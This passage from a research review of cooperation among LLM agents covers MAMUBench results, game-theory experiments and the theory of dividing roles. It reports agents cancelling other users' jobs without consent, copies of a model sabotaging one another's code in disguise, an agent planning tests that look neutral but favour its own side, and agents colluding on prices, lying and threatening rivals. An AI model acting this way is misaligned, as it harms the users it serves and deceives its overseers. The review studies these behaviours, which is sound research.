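The teams did worse here despite using more computation, which may have helped teams in some earlier comparisons. A single pass through the API key, clinic and personal-assistant scenarios with Opus 5 takes about 5.4 billion tokens across all conditions, and the messaging team accounts for 3.4 billion of them. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing these three environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

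#### Too little action and too much

In the API key environment, fewer agents acted in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10%, or fewer than two agents, in teams of sixteen. Each agent started with only its own user's request, so it had to ask the others to learn how its jobs ranked against theirs. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

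When agents that can't talk do act, the result may be no better. In one Anthropic experiment, agents competed for places in a job queue by repeatedly submitting requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent may well raise the group's result by cancelling another user's minor job to make room for an important one, but that user is unlikely to consider this cooperation, and the group score does not reflect their objection.

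#### Fixes that worked in one place and not another

Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead to the Claude teams in the API key environment. The lead directed the other agents and had no jobs of its own. Every version with a lead beat the team without one, whatever the team's size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, the lead's team even did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

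The merge queue shows more clearly why a lead helps. Teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first in 19 to 49% of cases, no better than a random order, whereas the coordinator did so in 97 to 100%. Teams of both Claude models reached 97% of the best result when a lead announced which fix to drop and every agent's instructions included the release manager's priorities. But Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priorities alone and no lead. Sonnet 5 teams also managed without a lead if their instructions told them to drop the last fix.

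Each agent still acted for its own user, and one user's fix had to miss the release. The agents accepted this once they knew the order, so their earlier failure probably came from not knowing who should give way rather than from refusing to. The evidence is thin because the study used only three scenarios and ran each one just five times in the version with a lead.

In the clinic, some of the loss came from scattered information. In half of the scenarios, patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. GPT-5.6-sol's team trailed its coordinator by 4 percentage points when the facts came in one call (92.8% against 96.8%) and by almost 36 points when they came over several (56.9% against 92.6%). Opus 5's team was 12 points behind even when each patient gave all the facts at once. Its agents often booked an urgent patient for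 a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Messages did not help Opus 5 in the clinic either. Its silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could send messages. The silent agents could still read shared notes about each patient, which let them coordinate through a shared environment, as in the work of Abrahamsson and colleagues.

Three instructions raised the clinic teams' scores above their coordinators', to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The instructions told agents to give every urgent patient an appointment that day, act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, and make the booking before ending the call. Only the second instruction concerns teamwork. The coordinators didn't have these instructions and might have improved with them too, so the result doesn't show that a team would beat a coordinator given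 the same instructions.

The agents in the personal-assistant environment talked to one another but often acted before reading the replies. The agent that placed the order was sent the special request in 94 to 99% of runs, but had it in context when making its decision in only 47 to 67%. Agents with the request in context honoured it 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% for those without it.

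Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude runs with several changes. The table gives the share of reruns that honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

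The first row is a control that shows how many of these failures were due to chance. A lead agent made no difference here, presumably because it can also order before reading its messages.

None of this isolates the effect of having separate principals, because the coordinator differs from the team in three ways: it knows every request, it makes every decision, and no single user has a special claim on it. A team of separate agents that all served the whole group would have helped separate the effects of these differences, but the study did not include one.

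### Contradictory instructions for the same code

The users in *Worse Together* could usually reach a tolerable compromise. No such compromise was possible in an Anthropic experiment with three copies of one model. Each copy had to translate the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, into a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

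Copies of every model soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work, sometimes in disguise, and tried to protect their own.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: by force, when one agent shut the others out; passively, when all but one gave up; by truce, when every agent agreed to it; or without a settlement. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and both models left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

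The 98% figure slightly overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved, because it counts only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then undid the damage and negotiated. A more capable model can also lock its rivals out faster, and Anthropic concludes that willingness to get along with others does not simply rise with ability.

In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes to the others, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. This left the assignment unfinished, but asking was probably the best option because no outcome could have satisfied all three instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their own instructions. These agents were still bargaining for their own side within the rules they had agreed on. The agent working in the language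 Rust, for example, reasoned privately about tests that would look neutral but favour Rust.

Rivals may also cooperate at others' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this matching as collusion too, but equal prices are not enough to establish it, because sellers with the same costs would also reach equal, though much lower, prices if they competed fiercely.

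### What made the agents cooperate

The fight over the code is the best evidence that the models' dispositions matter. All the models had the same task and instructions, yet the older ones mostly kept fighting or won by force, while Mythos 5 nearly always made peace. Ability may explain part of this difference, since foreseeing how another agent will react is partly a skill. But it can't explain why Opus 5 never touched another user's jobs when other models in the same position did so several times per run.

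Training can change such dispositions quickly. According to Anderson, Claude models began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained them for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Training may also make agents more cooperative in the sense of going along with their group, whatever it is doing. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training models to serve as subagents made them more inclined to defer to other agents, and that this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

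A shared goal in the prompt did not stop the game-building agents from abandoning hundreds of changes or retreating to their own files. The programmers' agents in the merge queue had no common goal, but a list of priorities brought them close to the best possible result. Instructions seem to help most when they settle a question that the agents can't answer for themselves, such as whose work comes first.

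Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, reaches a similar conclusion about teams that do share a goal. The paper builds on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, which found that teams can get more done than one agent while behaving less ethically. Jones gave teams ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of which was a system for sorting patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole product was safe, and more likely to explain a problem away or treat it as someone else's job. Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish written safety requirements. Letting agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

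Like the lead in the API key environment and the block on unread messages, both remedies change the structure of the team without changing the model. They also require someone with the authority to impose them. The owner of an ordering service can stop agents from checking out too early, and a company can appoint a lead for its own agents. But when agents belonging to strangers meet in an unmanaged workspace, as Paliskara and colleagues point out, there may be no lead or common procedure, and much more then depends on how the models tend to treat one another.

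## Cooperation between agents with rival interests

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 agents in competitive situations without asking them to cooperate. They left out of the prompts any suggestions such as "you may cooperate" and terms such as "price war" that could reveal the experiment's purpose. They call cooperation spontaneous only if it develops during the run and does not come from prior knowledge or from the model's training to be agreeable.

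### Three competitive scenarios

In the first scenario, 24 agents held between zero and three rounds of group discussion, then each chose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. Their choices moved closer together as the discussion went on, and by the later rounds most agents were writing things like "I agree with the group's consensus".

The agents had little reason to compete, however, because under the prompt's rules every winner would receive the full 100 credits. If all 24 choose 30, they are equally close to the target of 20 and all win. An agent that switches to 20 wins alone but still gets 100 credits. The agents therefore faced a coordination problem: they had to agree on a number, and none of them gave anything up by doing so.

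The comparison with human data also comes from this game, which 61,140 people played for The New York Times in 2015. Both the people and the agents favoured 33, with smaller peaks at 0, 22, 50 and 66. But the comparison includes only agents that had not talked to each other, so it does not show that human cooperation grows in the same way. The puzzle is also famous enough that the usual answers may have been in GPT-4's training data.

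In the second scenario, two firms set prices for up to 1,200 rounds. The Nash equilibrium price was 6, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 8. When the firms could not communicate, prices settled at about 7 by round 400. When they could, they began agreeing on prices within 30 rounds, much as Anthropic's sellers agreed on minimum prices, and their prices ended up near 8. When Wu and colleagues cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8.

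The firms have a real conflict of interest here, since each can gain in the short run by undercutting its rival. Wu and colleagues argue that the slow rise in prices rules out prior knowledge, because agents that already knew about collusion would have set a price of 8 immediately. But the agents did not know how demand depended on prices, so even an agent determined to collude from the start would have needed time to find the best price.

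The third scenario had 100 agents escape from a room with three exits after an earthquake. Over five runs, all 500 agents got out within 50 rounds when they could talk to their neighbours, compared with 499 when they could not. Communication spread the agents more evenly across the exits, but its effect on speed was small and inconsistent. The silent groups were slightly ahead after 15 rounds but behind after 30.

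### Bidding and production games

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used two games with exact Nash predictions. In the network allocation game, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. With two agents that value the whole capacity at 2, agent 1's payoff is

2x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

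Agent 1 does best when 2x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1. If both agents bid the same amount, this gives the Nash bid of 0.5. Both would be better off if they lowered their bids equally, because each would pay less for the same share.

The other game is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. With two firms, firm 1 earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). Its most profitable quantity is (15 − x₂) / 2, so at the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 5. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75.

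The agents ran on Gemini Pro. The payoffs in the table follow from the two formulas, and the last column shows what an agent could earn in one round by exploiting a cooperative partner.

| Game | Nash prediction | Agents' choices | Payoff at Nash | Payoff if both cooperate | Payoff from exploiting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network allocation | 0.5 | Fell towards 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
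| Cournot | 5.0 | 3.75 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 31.6 |

In both games the agents gave up a short-term gain, but in the network game their prompt included instructions to do so. They were told that lower bids would help everyone, given a "low-bid cooperation state" as their goal, and instructed to match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents prompted to maximise profit in the current round alone went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents prompted simply to maximise profit over many rounds changed their choices only slowly. Yao and colleagues do not print the prompt used for the cooperative Cournot result, but it probably contained a similar hint, since they say that agents cooperate when they know one player's gain need not be another's loss.

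### Did fairness cause the cooperation?

Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that concern for fairness was central. Written reasoning is weak evidence of a cause because a model can give a plausible explanation that had little influence on its choice. The model can also repeat its prompt. For example, one agent in the network game wrote that the "Key Insight" for collaboration was already working, using a heading from its instructions.

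The paper's mathematical model describes an agent as maximising its own payoff, plus θ times the other agents' payoffs, minus a penalty for unequal choices with weight γ. The model does not provide an independent check, because Yao and colleagues used the written reasoning to derive the rules for how θ and γ change, and fitted those rules to the same games. Each move also provides only one equation for the two unknown weights. For example, when a rival raised its output to 5.625, the agent responded with 5.0. Yao and colleagues explain this with θ = 0 and γ = 1, but θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9 fit equally well.

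The agents' behaviour at the end of the game counts against the fairness explanation. The cooperating agent raised its output to 4.5 in the second-to-last round and to 5.25, its best response, in the last. An agent that cooperated to protect its future profits would have reason to stop cooperating as the game ended, whereas one that valued fairness for its own sake would not.

A better test changes the supposed cause of an agent's choice and measures whether the choice changes too. For example, researchers could remove the hints about collaboration, or replace the agent's reasoning about fairness with reasoning about profit before it chooses.

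### When agents need to act differently

In pricing and production games, two agents can cooperate by making the same choice. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a shared resource that fails if too many agents request it. In their main comparison, the resource could serve two of four agents per round, and the agents could not communicate. An agent scored a point if it requested the resource and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it made no request and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

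As a baseline, Mori and Johnson had each agent request the resource with probability 2/4, so that average demand matched capacity. The system then overloads whenever three or four agents request it, which happens in 5/16 of rounds.

| Agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.25% |
| Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% |
| Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% |

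The larger models did worst, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personality prompts and other settings may also have differed between the two groups. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with their other results. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so the average agent should have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 larger-model agents in this setting belong to a cluster whose members averaged 20.6%.

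The personality prompts had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three with capacity for one, overload ranged from 25% when the prompts called every agent cautious to 89% when they called every agent optimistic. The optimistic agents caused overloads mainly by making requests too often. Mori and Johnson instead attribute overloads to agents that reason alike and therefore act together, but the agents' choices within these groups were nearly uncorrelated from round to round.

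The paper also sorts agents by behaviour into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic "tribes". These are weak candidates for emergent roles, because an agent's prompt partly determined its tribe. For example, most agents prompted to be cautious became conservative, and about three-quarters of those prompted to be optimistic became opportunistic.

### Communication or lessons from earlier games

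Communication can help agents that have no other way to coordinate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a test of this in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player gets 10 points if all hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 points and the stag hunters get nothing. Without communication, groups of four different models never chose the stag. When each agent could first send one word, they chose the stag 96.7% of the time, and the most common word was "stag".

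The Stag Hunt tests trust more than willingness to sacrifice, because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them. Madmoun and Lahlou also used a public goods game, where the conflict is sharper. Each of the four players gets 20 tokens per round. Their contributions to a common pot are multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so a contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it. Players can also pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

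Communication raised contributions in this game from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. At those contribution rates, ten rounds without punishment would have paid about 258 and 285 tokens. Punishment therefore reduced the average payoff per player by about 73 tokens without communication and 158 with it.

With a multiplier of 4, communication raised contributions from 55% to 100%. At this multiplier, each contributed token returned a full token to the agent that gave it, so agents lost nothing by contributing and their interests no longer conflicted.

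Madmoun and Lahlou compared communication with staged training. In the training, agents played a series of simpler games, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that was added to their next prompt; the models' weights did not change. Agents that went through the full series earned 153.6 tokens in the public goods game with punishment, 27.4% less than agents without any training.

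Many of the lessons came from three-round games and recommended defecting early. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced these lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same series earned 251.1 tokens. This is better evidence than written reasoning alone, because changing the lessons changed the results. It does not show that staged training must fail, since agents might have learned something else from a series that began with successful cooperation.

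### Three explanations

Agents might cooperate with rivals because developers trained them to be helpful, because they imitate human text about games such as the prisoner's dilemma, or because they expect cooperation to earn them more points in future rounds. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly with the prisoner's dilemma. In its usual form, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

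Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but cooperating can be better if the game may continue. Suppose a player expects its partner to cooperate until the first defection and never again. If the probability of another round is δ, cooperating throughout has an expected total score of 3/(1 − δ), while defecting now has one of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2.

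The explanations make different predictions about what should happen when researchers change the experiment:

| Change | Training to be helpful | Imitation of text | Reasoning about future rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model without helpfulness training | Less cooperation | Little change | Little change, if it reasons equally well |
| Rename the game and its actions | Little change | Large change | Little change |
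| Make cooperation pay best in every round | Full cooperation | Familiar defections may remain | Full cooperation |
| Change partners every round | Little change | Depends on the text | Less cooperation |

#### Renamed games

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four models play 50 rounds each. They removed the game's name, rescaled its payoffs without changing the equilibrium, and finally renamed the actions Circle and Square. The table shows the share of cooperative choices.

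| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models' steady cooperation depended on the actions being labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". This is evidence that the models weren't reasoning carefully about payoffs, which were the same under either set of labels. The cooperation could still have come from either imitation or helpfulness training, because a model trained to be agreeable might also favour an action called "Cooperate".

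Two further results suggest that the habit comes from text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the model already had the same internal tendency to cooperate before instruction training, which adjusted the tendency but did not create it. In the smallest model, changing the internal numbers along one direction raised the probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5%. Unlike an agent's written reasoning, this intervention shows that something inside the model affects the choice.

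#### Changed payoffs

Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small open models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation paid more in every round whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated through the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known pattern in the ordinary game, and the model seems to have reproduced it here even though the usual reason for it was absent and defecting only lost points.

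Three of ten models showed such pointless final defections, so not all models imitated in this way. Some choices followed neither payoffs nor a familiar pattern. For example, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

#### New partners and longer memories

If agents cooperate for the sake of future rounds, they should cooperate less with partners they won't meet again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most models showed no such drop. The largest drop was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%.

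*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer memories eroded cooperation among agents, even though remembering more should make it easier to reward cooperation and punish defection. The agents knew that another round was very likely, typically with a 99% chance. Remembering more past defections may have made them less forgiving.

Some evidence does favour strategic reasoning. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that Qwen3 and Phi4 agents needed repeated interaction to keep cooperating. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. The larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study stopped cooperating against the small Llama, which nearly always defected. But responding to what a partner has just done does not require planning ahead. The Gemini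 agents that stopped cooperating in the last round of the Cournot game are better evidence of planning, although Qwen3-32B's final defections show that a model can also copy this pattern.

#### The effect of training

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than model size or reasoning ability did. This suggests that how a company trains its models matters too, but companies also use different training text.

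Comparing the same model before and after alignment training, which teaches it to give answers people approve of, removes most of that difference. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, made this comparison for 120 pairs of models. In games with several rounds, the unaligned version predicted human choices better in 213 comparisons and the aligned version in 22. The aligned versions did better on one-shot games. They conclude that alignment shifts models towards predicting how people should behave rather than how they do. Because they tested predictions about people, the result doesn't establish that alignment makes agents cooperate more when they play.

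Reasoning can also reduce cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas and the reasoning model o1 in 16%. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's repeated game, step-by-step reasoning reduced Llama 70B's cooperation from full to almost none. Much of the cooperation in the standard game therefore looks like a tendency that models learn from text and that later training can strengthen or weaken. Few of these tests used models close to the best of late 2026, which may reason more consistently about future rounds.

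The habit may explain less of the agents' behaviour in the pricing game, where they chose numbers and had no option called "Cooperate". Running that game with a known final round, or with a new rival each round, would help show whether the firms kept prices high for the sake of later profits.

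## The game theory of dividing roles

Most agents in frameworks such as ChatDev share the goal of finishing the same program, so unlike firms in a pricing game, they have no reason to undercut each other. But they still have to take on different jobs. Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before language models existed, and their results help explain which parts of a framework divide the roles.

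### Two agents and two jobs

Suppose two agents have to write a program and review it. Each picks one of the two jobs without knowing the other's choice. Both get a payoff of 1 if they pick different jobs and 0 if they pick the same one.

| | Agent 2 writes | Agent 2 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 writes** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 reviews** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both outcomes with a payoff of 1 are Nash equilibria, since an agent that switched jobs alone would cause a clash. They are called pure equilibria because each agent picks one action with certainty.

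There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the agents choose at random. Let p be the probability that agent 2 writes. Agent 1 then gets 1 − p on average from writing and p from reviewing, so the two jobs have equal average payoffs only if p = 1/2. By symmetry, agent 1 also writes with probability 1/2. The agents therefore take different jobs with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The mixed equilibrium is unstable. If agent 2 writes 60% of the time, agent 1 does best by always reviewing, and agent 2 then does best by always writing. A slight difference between the agents can therefore lead to a perfect split if they notice it and respond, but identical agents have no difference to notice.

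The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the three equilibria they will play. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, points out for a related game that a theory for selecting among equilibria has to pick the mixed one if the numbering of the players can't affect the result. By that reasoning, identical agents should expect to clash half the time.

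### More agents, more ways to clash

With n agents and n jobs, there are n! ways to give each agent its own job. If the team gets a payoff of 1 only when every job is done, each of these assignments is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches leaves its own job undone. If the agents each choose a job independently and uniformly at random, they cover every job with probability n!/nⁿ.

| Agents and jobs | Perfect assignments | Chance of one at random |
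|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 22.2% |
| 5 | 120 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.04% |

With three or more agents, this payoff also creates bad equilibria. If all five agents write and one switches to reviewing, three jobs are still undone, so no agent gains by switching. If the team instead earned a point for each job covered, any agent on a duplicated job would gain by taking an empty one, and the only pure equilibria would be the assignments that cover every job. Random choice would also score better, because five agents would cover 3.4 jobs on average.

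Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that n!/nⁿ is the highest possible success rate for n agents that choose independently from the same probabilities, so a cleverer shared strategy cannot exceed it. The limit holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is.

Every agent gets a payoff of 1 in every perfect assignment, so the agents' interests don't conflict. Making them more eager to help would not raise the 3.8%. They need a way to arrive at the same assignment, which is a problem of equilibrium selection.

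### Labels and focal points

A label is the simplest way to tell identical agents apart, but a label alone doesn't divide the work. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a small Qwen model collect eight coloured balls within ten steps. A ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. In one version, the prompts called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower". At temperature 0, where the model's choice of words is not random, the pair never finished the task, with or without these names. The names didn't specify which ball each agent should take, and both agents picked the ball that stood out most, clashed, and then revised their choices in the same way.

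The agents also need a shared rule that connects labels to jobs, and they may be able to guess one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other time and place would have worked just as well if both had chosen it, but this one stood out. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. When agents divide jobs, the focal point has to be a whole assignment, such as "the first agent takes the first job on the list".

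Language models are often good at finding focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by giving the same answer. The models often matched or beat people, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote a long justification before choosing the first option on the list. Choosing the first option works well for matching if both agents see the same list, but two unlabelled agents that do this when dividing jobs will both take the first job.

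*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in single-round games without communication, telling each model only that the other player was running the same model. On the paper's scale, 0 is the payoff at a Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 the worst. Several small open models scored well when the players had to match but below −0.5 when they had to differ.

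GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required the players to choose different actions. Indistinguishable copies could not have scored this high, because they can't beat the mixed equilibrium in such a game. The copies must have differed in some way, most likely in their positions as Player 1 and Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player index to break the tie.

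Differences between agents can also do harm, because some tasks need several agents to do the same thing at once. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities with which two agents choose task k, and define their overlap as Σ min(pₖ, qₖ). Yuan and colleagues show that the agents are certain to choose different tasks only if the overlap is 0, and that the probability of their choosing the same task is no greater than the overlap. A fixed difference in preferences that leads them to choose different tasks will also do so when they need to choose the same one, so a useful role has to specify which of the two each situation requires.

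### Conventions

The dropped phone call from the start of this report has a well-known solution. In Oberlin, Ohio, the home town of the philosopher David Lewis, the custom was for the original caller to ring back. Who made the call doesn't affect how much either person wants to talk, so it serves only as a label for telling the two people apart.

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis described a convention as a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do. It is arbitrary because another rule would also have worked. When a phone call is cut off, for example, the rule could be that the caller rings back or that the person who received the call does. A convention does not need enforcement, because anyone who breaks it alone makes the result worse for themselves as well as for others.

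### History and talk

Agents without a convention may be able to create one. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination problem and can use an earlier success as a focal point. In the game of two jobs, both agents can choose at random until they pick different jobs, then keep those jobs. This takes two rounds on average, and 97% of pairs succeed within five.

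After agents have divided two jobs successfully once, they still have to interpret that precedent in the same way. "Keep your job" and "swap jobs" both work if both agents follow the same rule, but if one keeps its job and the other swaps, they end up doing the same job. Goyal and Janssen examine Haller and Crawford's paper to see how far learning by perfectly rational agents can ensure coordination. Agents need something beyond rationality to make one interpretation of the past more natural than another.

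History can also help agents divide roles only if something first makes them differ. Two agents that respond identically to the same input and have had identical experiences will take the same action and have identical experiences again. *LoopBench* (2025) tests agents arranged in a ring, each trying to show a different colour from its neighbours. Simple deterministic methods provably fail at this task for that reason, so the test leaves them out. Its language-model agents see their past choices and write themselves private notes. Randomness in word choice can produce a first difference, which the history and notes can then preserve.

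Talking has the same limitation if both agents talk at once. Suppose each announces a job at random, and they keep those jobs if they differ and choose again at random if they match. Their chance of success is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is better than the 1/2 they would get without talking, but they can still clash. If they speak in turn, the second agent can take whatever job the first has left, and they always succeed. The first agent has no reason to lie about its choice, since a clash would be just as bad for it. The order of speaking distinguishes the agents, as a label would. This fits Dochkina's results, in which agents that read finished work in turn did much better than agents that announced their roles simultaneously.

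### A shared signal

An outside signal can also divide the jobs. If both agents see the same coin, they can agree that agent 1 writes on heads and agent 2 writes on tails. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, generalises this idea. A chance device suggests an action to each player, and the suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For every player i, every suggested action a and every alternative b, this requires

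Σₛ P(a, s) × [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where s stands for the actions suggested to the other players, P for the probability of a set of suggestions and uᵢ for player i's payoff.

A shared coin is especially useful when both agents prefer the same job. Suppose the writer gets 2 and the reviewer gets 1, but both get 0 if they choose the same job. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent writes with probability 2/3. They split the jobs only 44% of the time, and each gets 2/3 on average. With the coin, they always split the jobs, and each gets 1.5 on average. The agent assigned to review would prefer to write, but it knows that the other agent is writing, so switching would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

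Private suggestions can give players a higher average payoff than a public coin. In Aumann's example, two players each choose to yield or insist. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both insist; otherwise the one who insists gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mixed equilibrium gives each player about 4.67 on average, and a public coin that decides who insists gives 4.5. Suppose instead that a mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only its own part. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other was also told to yield. It expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from insisting, so it obeys, and the average payoff is 5.

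Forges and Ray (2024) report in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that a vast majority of participants in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's advice, though it is hard to establish why.

### The theory of teams

A person who designs the whole group can choose its equilibrium. Marschak (1955) introduced the team as a particularly simple form of organisation in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, and later developed the theory with Roy Radner. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory covers who should decide what, who should know what, and which rules they should then follow.

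To compare fixed roles with flexible ones, suppose each of two agents is the better writer for half of all tasks, and agent 1 can see which agent is better for the current task. A program is worth 1 if the better writer produces it and 0.6 otherwise. With fixed roles, the same agent always writes, so the average value is 0.8. If agent 1 instead announces who should write, the value is 1 minus any loss from sending the message. Flexible roles are therefore better only if that loss is below 0.2.

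### How the frameworks break the tie

Most of the frameworks' devices correspond to one of these solutions:

| Device | Counterpart in the theory | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts in CAMEL and ChatDev | Labels with a rule attached | Who does which job |
| MetaGPT's operating procedures | A convention | What each agent produces and who uses it |
| AutoGen's group chat manager | A shared signal | Who acts next |
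| Finished work that later agents can read | Talking in turn | Which jobs are still open |
| Riedl's personas | Labels without a rule | Only that the agents differ |

CAMEL's job titles had so little effect in the dice-game example partly because they were only labels. Explicit rules attached to the positions of "AI user" and "AI assistant" divided the work.

MetaGPT's procedures are only partly a convention in Lewis's sense. People keep a convention because they expect others to keep it, whereas MetaGPT's code makes an agent wait until the right documents arrive. The content of the documents is closer to a convention. If the other agents expect the architect's file structure, an engineer agent whose goal is a working program does best by following it. When engineers ignored the structure in later tests, they failed to do what the common goal required rather than pursuing a rival interest.

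AutoGen's manager has more power than Aumann's mediator, because players can disobey the mediator's suggestions but AutoGen's agents can't speak out of turn. A program that picked speakers at random would also prevent clashes, but a good language model is useful because some speaking orders suit the task better than others.

In all three frameworks, the designer supplied the tie-breaker that determines which agent takes which role. Roles are closer to emergent when identical agents develop a precedent from small chance differences, or agree on roles by talking without instructions on how to decide.

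### When reviewing has a private cost

So far, no agent has lost anything by taking a particular job. Now suppose that everyone gets 1 if at least one agent reviews the code, but each agent that reviews loses 0.3. If nobody reviews, everyone gets 0. This is the volunteer's dilemma. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) used it to analyse situations in which each person hopes someone else will act.

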